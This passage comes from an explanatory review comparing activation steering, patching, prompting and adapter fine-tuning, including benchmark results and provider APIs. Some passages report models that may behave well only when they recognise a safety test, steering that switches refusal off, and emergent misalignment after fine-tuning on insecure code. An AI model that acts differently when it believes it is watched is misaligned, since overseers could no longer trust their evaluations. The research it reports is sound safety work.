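This removes the component along $r$ and replaces it with $w \cdot h + b$, a value that depends on the hidden state. Projection is the special case in which $w$ and $b$ are zero. With several directions, a matrix $R$ takes the place of $r$:

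$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$

Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the desired outputs more likely, which does require gradients through the frozen layers.

**Prompt Steering Replacement**, or PSR, lets the strength vary from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed it after measuring what an instruction in the prompt does to hidden states. They had a model write an answer under an instruction to be sycophantic, for instance, and then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the two sets of hidden states showed the instruction's effect on each token. In Llama-3.2-3B it was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. PSR imitates this with a small function that calculates the strength from the hidden state:

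$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v$, where $\lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$

With $w = (0, 0, 1)$, $b = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the three-number example gives $\lambda = 1$ for $(1, 2, 2)$, which becomes $(4, 1, 2)$, and $\lambda = 0$ for $(2, 0, -2)$, so that token doesn't change.

Heyman and Vandeputte learn $v$, $w$ and $b$ either by matching the steered hidden states to those that the instruction produced, or by making the answer written under the instruction more likely. For persona traits, they train only on answers that another model has judged coherent and true to the trait, so that PSR learns from cases where the instruction worked. The first method needs gradients through the language model because it also matches hidden states at layers after the steered one.

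| Method | Change to the hidden state | Needed to build it | Needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $h + \alpha v$ | Read | Write |
| Principal component | $h + \alpha u$ | Read | Write |
| Linear classifier | $h + \alpha w$ | Read | Write |
| Projection | $h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$ | Read | Read and write |
| ReFT (LoReFT) | $h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ | Read, write and gradients | Read and write |
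| PSR | $h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v$ | Read, write and gradients | Read and write |

### Is a concept really a direction?

Most steering methods assume that a model represents a concept as one direction in activation space. They also assume that the component along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present, and that the same direction works in every context. For steering to work, later layers must use this component to produce the target behaviour, and ideally they use it for nothing else.

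That steering works at all is evidence for the assumption. If a concept were scattered across unrelated patterns, averaging over hundreds of questions would leave nothing useful. Panickssery and colleagues had clear successes, such as with corrigibility (accepting correction from people). In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction was enough to switch refusal on or off in chat models, which made refusal look like an especially simple case.

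*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions in the model's activations. Steering along any of them led to similar refusal rates, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Removing one direction, built from a mixture of all 11 kinds, suppressed refusals broadly. Refusal therefore seems to have a large shared component plus parts specific to each kind, and a direction extracted from only one kind contains some of both.

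Adding a steering vector can reduce the behaviour it is meant to increase. In the same 13B model, the average probability of a sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. It fell to 0.56 when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector, but it also fell slightly, to 0.60, when they added it. Heyman and Vandeputte found that training PSR to match the hidden states barely reduced the error for several formatting instructions. They take this as a sign that one direction can't capture what these instructions do.

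A steering vector can also mix useful and harmful changes. Feng and colleagues steered an attention head's output in Llama 2 7B Chat while the model answered yes-or-no questions. An existing method that steered all 128 numbers in the output raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%. Steering just one of them raised it to 74.5%, while steering several others lowered it. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so luck may explain part of its lead. But they also found that steering different numbers made different words more likely, and steering the best one made the correct "yes" more likely. Treating a concept as a direction is a useful approximation, but researchers have to test it for each behaviour and model.

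### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another to find out what causes an output. They don't need to assume that a concept is a direction, because they copy the whole vector.

A researcher might run the prompt "The capital of France is" and save the model's hidden states, then run "The capital of Japan is", replacing one hidden state with a saved one. For instance, the hidden state at "Japan" after layer 10 could be replaced with the one from "France" at the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied vector contained enough information about the country to change the answer.

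Usually the change is partial, so researchers measure it. Let $m$ be the logprob of "Paris" minus the logprob of "Tokyo". The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

$\dfrac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Japan}}}{m_{\text{France}} - m_{\text{Japan}}}$

If $m$ is 6 in the France run, −6 in the Japan run and 3 after patching, the share is $9/12$, or 75%.

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the relevant information is. The words before the country are the same in both prompts, so their hidden states are too, which leaves two positions to test. In a model with 32 layers, this takes 64 patched runs. If patching the country's token changes the answer in early layers, and patching the final "is" changes it in later ones, the model must have moved the information from one token to the other between those layers. Researchers can then patch individual attention heads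 to find which ones moved it.

Patching requires reading and writing, and logprobs for the words being compared. For large models, where separate runs get expensive, researchers can use a gradient to estimate the effect of every patch at once:

$m_{\text{patched}} \approx m_{\text{Japan}} + (h_{\text{France}} - h_{\text{Japan}}) \cdot \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial h}$

The gradient here comes from the Japan run. The estimate is least reliable for big changes, so researchers check the most important patches by running them.

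Heyman and Vandeputte use a similar swap to measure each layer's contribution to following an instruction. They feed a layer the hidden states from a run with the instruction, but replace those at the instruction's tokens with states from a run without it. The resulting change in the output shows how much that layer contributes by attending directly to the instruction's tokens.

### What these interventions can show that prompts can't

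Adding "be honest" to a prompt may make a model's answers more truthful, but it also changes hidden states at every layer, so a researcher can't tell from the answers which change mattered. Steering or patching a single activation leaves the prompt, the weights and all earlier steps unchanged. If the probabilities for the next token then shift, the change to that activation caused the shift. The comparison is cleanest for one token, because once the model writes a different word, that word also affects what follows.

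Researchers also need to rule out that adding any vector of similar size would have had the same effect. As a control, Yang and colleagues randomly shuffle the examples between the positive and negative groups before calculating the difference in means, so the resulting vector has no systematic connection to the concept.

Interventions are especially useful when a prompt would interfere with what it is meant to test. For example, a model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. Telling it that the situation is real doesn't rule this out, because the statement itself may make it suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In another experiment, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, which changed how it communicated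 in coding tasks. Outside researchers couldn't run these tests because the models' weights aren't public.

An intervention shows what a hidden state can cause, but not whether that state ever occurs in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost certainly no prompt produces the same state as steering. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of those points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers both random vectors and vectors computed by difference in means. It also shows that even a vector chosen to match a real prompt's state at one token won't match it at the next. The proof doesn't cover models with quantised weights.

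Exact matches are a strict standard, though. Adding 0.0001 to one number in a hidden state would also produce a state that no prompt reaches, and the output would hardly change. The distance between a steered state and the states that prompts can reach matters more. For evidence on this, Mishra and colleagues rely on experiments with three small models, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The algorithm recovered prompts from unsteered states but found no match for steered states, even at the first token. However, it searched only for prompts of the same length.

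They also gave Llama-3.2-1B prompts with up to 64 examples of the behaviour that steering had produced. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved as it did under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Heyman and Vandeputte found something similar for sycophancy. Adding a constant vector moved the hidden states at that layer further from those produced by an instruction, although later layers partly corrected this. So when steering produces a behaviour, researchers can't assume that prompts cause it in the same way, or at all. Patching is less prone to this problem because each copied vector comes from a real prompt, but combining it with the rest of another run can still create an unusual state.

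### Steering through an API

For basic steering, a provider would have to let each request specify a layer, a vector, a strength and the tokens to change. To let researchers build their own vectors, it would also have to return the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for any prompt. This involves little data, since a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about eight kilobytes, and Cui and Chen put a steering vector for a seven-billion-weight model at under ten kilobytes. Projection would need an option to remove a component, while patching would need an option to overwrite a hidden state, plus logprobs for words the researcher chooses. For ReFT and PSR, the provider would also have to compute gradients or run the training itself.

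A provider can reveal less by calculating the vector for the user, as the German company Aleph Alpha does in its software for hosting models. Aleph Alpha's *Steering* explains how users upload pairs of formal and slang sentences and receive an ID to include in later requests. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrases "You are an honest man" as "You're a straight shooter, no games." Users never see a hidden state or the vector, and the requests in the guide have no field for the layer or strength. Operators can also define concepts, and *Setting up worker-defined steering concepts* explains that they set the strength in a configuration file. This approach is convenient for changing a model's style, but it gives researchers little control over an experiment.

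Neuronpedia is a website for exploring model internals. Its *Steering* describes how signed-in users can enter their own vector and set its strength for any model the site runs. Goodfire offered an API for steering Llama 3.3 70B along directions the company had already identified, but the API is now deprecated, according to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

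These services are built around open-weight models. Among closed providers, Anthropic has offered steering to outsiders, but only in a limited test. In May 2024 it briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one internal feature strengthened. The feature was a direction Anthropic had found with a sparse autoencoder, a kind of auxiliary network. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking the model to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Users could turn this version on but couldn't choose which feature to strengthen.

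A month later, Anthropic's Alex Albert said in *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* (2024) that a few testers were using an API to find features and raise or lower them, and that he hoped to offer it more widely. In the sign-up form, Anthropic promised access to "a subset of Claude's internal features" for experiments only, and reserved the right to withdraw it at any time. The form didn't mention reading hidden states or submitting one's own vectors, so testers apparently couldn't use difference in means or patching. No general release seems to have followed, and no closed provider appears to offer steering to the public as of December 2026.

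Providers of closed models can still steer the models they serve. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, which listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use to make the model less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had changed this safeguard to send requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model instead. Undisclosed steering would worsen the credit assignment problem for researchers who use the API.

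## Does activation steering work better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Users of closed models normally can't steer them, but they can write prompts and sometimes pay for fine-tuning. For most purposes these seem to work as well as steering, so users seem to lose little control over how a model behaves. The best of the trained steering methods can change a behaviour more than a prompt does, but they also do more damage to the model's other abilities. Simple steering methods do worse than prompts on most tests.

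### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on one benchmark. It asks a model to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary questions. If the concept were cooking and the question were about tax, a good answer would bring cooking into useful tax advice. A second language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the question ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any one grade is low:

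$O = \dfrac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$, or 0 if any grade is 0

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte list scores of 0.731 for prompting and 0.714 for full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. Steering scored 0.178 with difference in means and 0.151 with features from sparse autoencoders.

The sparse autoencoders' poor result had a lot to do with how Wu and colleagues picked the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA. But LoRA had scored below prompting, so this result mostly changes the ranking among methods that need weights.

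### Counting the side effects

AxBench checks for only two kinds of damage, irrelevant answers and bad writing. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, checks for many more. It tests 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the main prompting baseline, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a short instruction for each concept, and the software puts it before the question.

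One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures efficacy, using AxBench's 0-to-2 grade for the concept. Three others cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency, graded as in AxBench
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
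- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

For each metric $j$, Yang and colleagues compare the score without steering, $x_j(0)$, with the score at steering strength $\alpha$, and divide by the metric's range $s_j$:

$d_j(\alpha) = \dfrac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$

They reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven values, so a composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

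Stronger steering generally increases both efficacy and side effects. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. The all-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement (A-PSR) raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a composite side effect of 0.11. Methods that calculate a direction from averages, such as difference in means, generally had worse trade-offs than methods that train the intervention based on its results.

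Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method beat prompting on efficacy and side effects at once. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method better than prompting.

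The finding also does not show that prompting is best. A prompt in this test has no strength setting, so it gives only one combination of efficacy and side effects. A method that is more effective but has more side effects can't be ranked above or below it.

Prompting has a clearer advantage when there are few training examples. With 24 labelled examples per concept on the larger model, A-PSR improved AxBench's overall score by 0.91 and LoRA improved it by 0.09, while prompting improved it by 1.06 without any.

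### What the methods gain and lose in five languages

Yang and colleagues tested how well steering carries over to other languages. They built each intervention from their usual training data, tried it on questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each answer's grades with those of the unsteered model in the same language. Both grades below run from 0 to 2, and "other" is the average of the four other languages.

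| Model | Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
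| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

On the smaller model in English, prompting raises the concept score by 0.96 points and lowers relevance by 0.11. A-PSR raises the concept score by about a third of a point more than prompting does, and lowers relevance by about a third of a point more. Difference in means raises the concept score only slightly more than it lowers relevance. In the other languages, it raises the concept score by the same amount as in English but lowers relevance by more than twice as much, so the loss is about twice the gain.

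A-PSR loses less relevance for its extra gain on the larger model, where it gains a third of a point on concept and loses 0.16 points on relevance. LoRA scores worse than prompting on both measures there. Prompting also loses more relevance in other languages than in English, but its loss in English is so small that its answers stay mostly on topic.

### Broad traits and exact words

Steering does better when the goal is broad. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested goals at three levels of detail in personality, sentiment and language (*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, 2026). The first level is something general to express, such as autonomy or high enthusiasm. The second specifies how to express it, for example with celebratory emphasis. The third requires a particular piece of text, such as the word "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini graded answers from three models with seven to nine billion weights.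 The scores below are harmonic means of the grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency, from 0 to 4, averaged over the three models and three subject areas. The RePS method trains the steering vector on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Method | General goal | Manner specified | Exact text specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
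| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For general goals, steering works about as well as a prompt without examples. A prompt with three examples does better, even though the steering methods had 70 training examples per goal. When the goal is an exact piece of text, difference in means has almost no effect, and RePS scores less than half as high as either prompt.

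Xu and colleagues compare their three levels to levels of human cognition, but there may be a simpler explanation. The model can use attention to copy the word "hooray" from a prompt. A fixed steering vector moves every hidden state in the same direction. This can make the whole answer more enthusiastic, but it is poorly suited to producing one particular word at a suitable point.

### Why A-PSR beats prompting on some tests

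In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte reported that the steering method A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the two-billion-parameter model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the nine-billion-parameter one. They also tried to give three models an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona. They adjusted each steering method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then graded how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

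| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | Difference in means, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

A-PSR's lead is tiny on the two Llama models and substantial on Qwen. Prompting did better on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. Some of these instructions contain a number, as in "three sections", which the steering methods can't take into account. When the instructions with numbers were excluded, one version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of four models.

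These results are consistent with SteerScope's data. Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, but they count drawbacks that AxBench either leaves out or lets a method offset with strengths elsewhere.

AxBench's score can rise even when a method makes answers less relevant. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept gets 0 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and scores 0 overall. If steering adds a vague mention of the concept but makes the answer only loosely relevant, the grades become 1, 1 and 2, and the score rises to 1.2. A method can therefore score well by getting the concept into more answers, even if many of them become less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown for the two-billion-parameter model fits this pattern: A-PSR's average concept grade was 1.06, compared with 0.72 for prompting, while its relevance grade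 was 1.43, compared with 1.76. Both differences were smaller on the larger model.

SteerScope keeps efficacy and side effects separate, so a gain in one doesn't offset a loss in the other. The nine side effects that AxBench doesn't measure probably matter even more than this separation. A-PSR's composite of 0.12 on the larger model means its losses on the eleven metrics total about 1.3. Judging by its English results in the language test, relevance and fluency contribute only about 0.15 of that. The rest would have to come from metrics such as knowledge, mathematics and safety, which a test of personas or concepts doesn't check.

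A-PSR can be slightly better than a prompt if a chatbot only has to talk in a certain way, but prompting is the safer choice if it also has to do maths or refuse dangerous requests.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

LoRA didn't clearly beat the best steering methods on AxBench or SteerScope, but both trained it on few examples. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) used more examples and a task with right and wrong answers: six models had to judge whether short arguments were logically valid. Models often judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, and accept, for instance, the invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water.

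The steering method trains small networks to predict the hidden state that the same argument would produce with letters in place of the nouns. It then moves the model's hidden states towards this prediction at several layers. The score is accuracy, lowered if a model does worse on arguments whose logic and plausibility conflict. In English, the models averaged 58.1 out of 100 without help, 72.0 when prompted to reason step by step, 95.9 after fine-tuning and 97.0 with steering.

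Prompting does much worse than fine-tuning and steering here, but those two methods had the advantage of learning from more than a thousand arguments of the same kind. Fine-tuning and steering are about equal. Each scored higher on three of the six models, and steering's higher average comes mostly from one of them, Mistral-7B. In other languages, fine-tuning leads on the three models with results for both methods, by 85.4 to 83.5 in widely used languages such as French and Chinese, and by 66.9 to 63.8 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The published averages for these languages slightly favour steering, but they cover six models for steering and only three for fine-tuning. Maraia and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on only one of their three splits of the data, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

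### Small models, AI judges and one layer

SteerScope's models date from 2024, and the largest model in any of these comparisons has about 14 billion weights. We don't know how steering and prompting would compare on a model like GPT-6 Astra. Prompting may well gain more from scale, since stronger models are better at following instructions. A-PSR's lead on AxBench fell from 0.14 on the smaller Gemma to 0.05 on the larger one, which fits this idea, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

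Most of the scores depend on language-model judges. AxBench and SteerScope both use GPT-4o-mini. For AxBench, five people each graded 30 answers, and their grades had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's and 0.57 with one another's. The judge is therefore about as good as one more person, but people agree with each other only moderately. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors, but not a judge's consistent preference for one style of answer.

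Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. Panickssery and colleagues got their strongest effects about 40% of the way through Llama 2, so some of these methods might have done better at another layer. The choice of layer doesn't affect A-PSR, which steers every layer and still had larger side effects than prompting.

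*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only which hidden states researchers use to build the intervention substantially changes how well steering works. Hidden states from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour worked best, and those from text that already contains the behaviour did not necessarily work well.

Steering fewer tokens may do less damage to a model's general abilities. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applied existing steering vectors only briefly, starting at the last token of the prompt, instead of throughout the answer. Later tokens can still attend to the changed state, much as they attend to an instruction. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect and preserved more of those abilities. The trade-off between the two was competitive with prompting and sometimes better.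 Prompting's lead in SteerScope may therefore come from how researchers usually apply steering vectors, and better methods could close the gap.

### What steering offers besides control

Researchers can set the strength of steering to any number. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "extremely" enthusiastic answers, but how much these words change the answers depends on the model. With steering, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed, increase the strength in small steps and see when the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues consider adjustable strength a good reason to use steering despite its side effects, because increasing the strength can produce stronger effects than their prompts did.

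Steering and prompting also work well together. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting test, adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised the share of instructions that Gemma-2-9B followed from 85.7% to 93.1%. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, although coherence fell by six points out of 100. Users of closed models can't combine the two methods, and in practice this may be a bigger loss than not being able to use steering alone.

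A direction can be useful for research even if it is bad at controlling the model. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a concept is present in a text. Difference in means was among the best methods at detection, although it did badly at steering. Detection only requires reading hidden states, so it has no side effects on the model's behavior.

Activation steering is useful for causal experiments that prompting can't replace, such as suppressing a model's representation of being tested. If the model then behaves worse, it may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the intervention may have damaged its ability to refuse harmful requests. Measuring side effects on unrelated tasks helps distinguish these explanations.

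## What does adapter training need, and can a fine-tuning API replace it?

Steering changes hidden states while a model runs, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model has learned. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter while the model's own weights stay frozen. Training most adapters requires gradients through the model, so researchers need either the weights or a host that computes the gradients. A fine-tuning API is enough to measure how new training data changes a model's answers, but it usually isn't enough to find out why. OpenAI will soon close its fine-tuning API.

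### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the usual kind of adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$W' = W + BA$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, which is 128 times fewer. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so the software can add it to $W$.

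The saving comes at a price. $A$ reduces the input to 16 numbers, and $B$ uses each of these to scale one fixed direction in the output. The adapter can therefore change the output along 16 directions at most. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$, $B$ is a single column $b$, and for an input $x$

$BAx = (a \cdot x)\, b$

The adapter adds the vector $b$ with a strength that depends on the input, much as Prompt Steering Replacement does. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two, meaning one or two independent directions, was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, whose matrices have up to 12,288.

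At the start of training, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. The software also multiplies $BA$ by a constant, which works much like adjusting the learning rate. After training, researchers can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, or they can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another.

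Training software keeps extra statistics for every weight it updates, and LoRA saves memory mainly by updating very few weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The adapter took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. In their tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

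Researchers can also train an artificial input and leave all the weight matrices unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors, which they call a soft prompt, in front of the prompt's embeddings and trained them. These vectors can take any values, while text is always converted to rows of the embedding table, so generally no text would produce a soft prompt.

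Five such vectors contained 20,480 numbers in Lester and colleagues' largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. With soft prompts of 100 vectors, they matched full fine-tuning of that model on a set of language-understanding tests, but did worse with smaller models. They couldn't interpret most of what the soft prompts had learned. Some vectors stayed close to the words they had started from, and the rest didn't correspond to any readable instruction.

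Prefix tuning trains the activations of made-up tokens at every layer. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) call these "virtual tokens" because the real tokens attend to them as they would to earlier text. In a model like Llama, this amounts to putting trained keys and values into the KV cache. With 0.1% as many trained parameters, prefix tuning did about as well as full fine-tuning at turning tables of data into sentences, but slightly worse at summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

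A text API cannot accept a soft prompt or a prefix, even if a researcher already has a good one, because it takes only text, which it converts to rows of its own embedding table.

### Where the gradients go

In LoRA, let $y = W'x$ be the output of an adapted matrix and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, which arrives from the later layers. Leaving out the constant, the chain rule gives

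$\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} g\, x^{\top}, \qquad \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (W + BA)^{\top} g$

The first two gradients update the adapter. The third carries the gradient back to earlier layers, and calculating it requires $W$. Training never changes the frozen weights but can't do without them. (Since $B$ starts at zero, so does the gradient for $A$, and the first step changes only $B$.)

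How far back the gradient has to go depends on where the trainable numbers are. The examples below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained | How far back the gradient goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, on the query matrix of every layer | Pairs of thin matrices | 4.2 million | To the earliest layer with an adapter |
| Prefix tuning, five tokens | Keys and values at every layer | 327,680 | To the attention step of the first layer |
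| Soft prompt, five tokens | Vectors placed before the prompt | 20,480 | Through every layer, to the input |

The researcher who supplies the training data doesn't have to be the one who computes these gradients, which is what makes fine-tuning APIs possible.

### What OpenAI's API let researchers control

A researcher with downloaded weights can choose the loss function, the amount of data and the layers to train, save copies of the model during training, and examine the finished adapter. OpenAI's fine-tuning API offered much less, even though Miller and colleagues considered it more customisable than others. As of June 2025, users could choose from eight models and three training methods, which used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or a score for each answer (reinforcement fine-tuning). Users could also set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier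 for the learning rate. During training, the API returned the loss on the training and held-out data and the share of training tokens predicted correctly.

| What a researcher may want to control | OpenAI's API | Tinker | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | One of three methods | The user's own | Any |
| Amount of data | 512 MB, unless OpenAI agreed to more | Set by the user's training loop | Limited by hardware |
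| Which weights change | OpenAI decided | LoRA adapters only | Any |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Apparently not for GPT-4o | Yes | Yes |
| Inspecting the trained adapter or weights | No | Yes, after download | Yes |

The data limit left room for sizable fine-tuning datasets. A set of 6,000 examples with 2,000 characters each takes up only about 12 megabytes. But the limit ruled out continued pretraining on a large collection of text. OpenAI also halved it from one gigabyte while Miller and colleagues were working on their study, which shows how little researchers can rely on such a service.

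Having no choice of loss function rules out work on new training methods. Miller and colleagues mention researchers at Princeton and the University of Virginia who developed a simpler way to train models on people's preferences. The researchers demonstrated it on two open-weight models and couldn't have tried it through OpenAI's API. A team that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the bar exam wrote that OpenAI's documentation limited their understanding of what even the permitted settings did.

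OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning API in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't start new jobs, but they can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base models.

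The choice of models for fine-tuning had already narrowed. One user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only GPT-4.1 models could still be fine-tuned on example answers, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned version to shut down on 23 October 2026.

The closest replacement is Gemini on Google Cloud, which customers can still tune, though they can't inspect its internals. Amazon Bedrock began offering fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, and later for Amazon's own Nova models. These models are old or relatively small, and researchers would need to check which ones Amazon still lets them tune. Switching providers also means starting again with a different model.

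### Emergent misalignment on closed models

Researchers can discover a lot through a fine-tuning API, and emergent misalignment is probably the best example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance.

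Betley and colleagues also needed to show that the insecure code, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused this. They trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither dataset had the same effect. These experiments vary only the training data and measure only the answers, so the API was enough.

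Other researchers have repeated the result on several models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned two closed models through OpenAI's API and two open-weight models through Tinker. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to the original eight questions for alignment, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
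|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. Training on secure code had little effect on the GPT models but lowered the scores of both Qwen models. It's hard to say why, because the training methods differed as well as the models. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's method as full fine-tuning, while they trained the Qwen models with rank-32 LoRA on Tinker.

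API users could also look for ways to prevent the problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had no access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, but they could change the learning rate. At 0.03 times the usual rate, the model still learned 97.7% of the coding task and showed 76.5% less misalignment. The result doesn't show what the learning rate changed inside the model.

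### What researchers learned from inside the models

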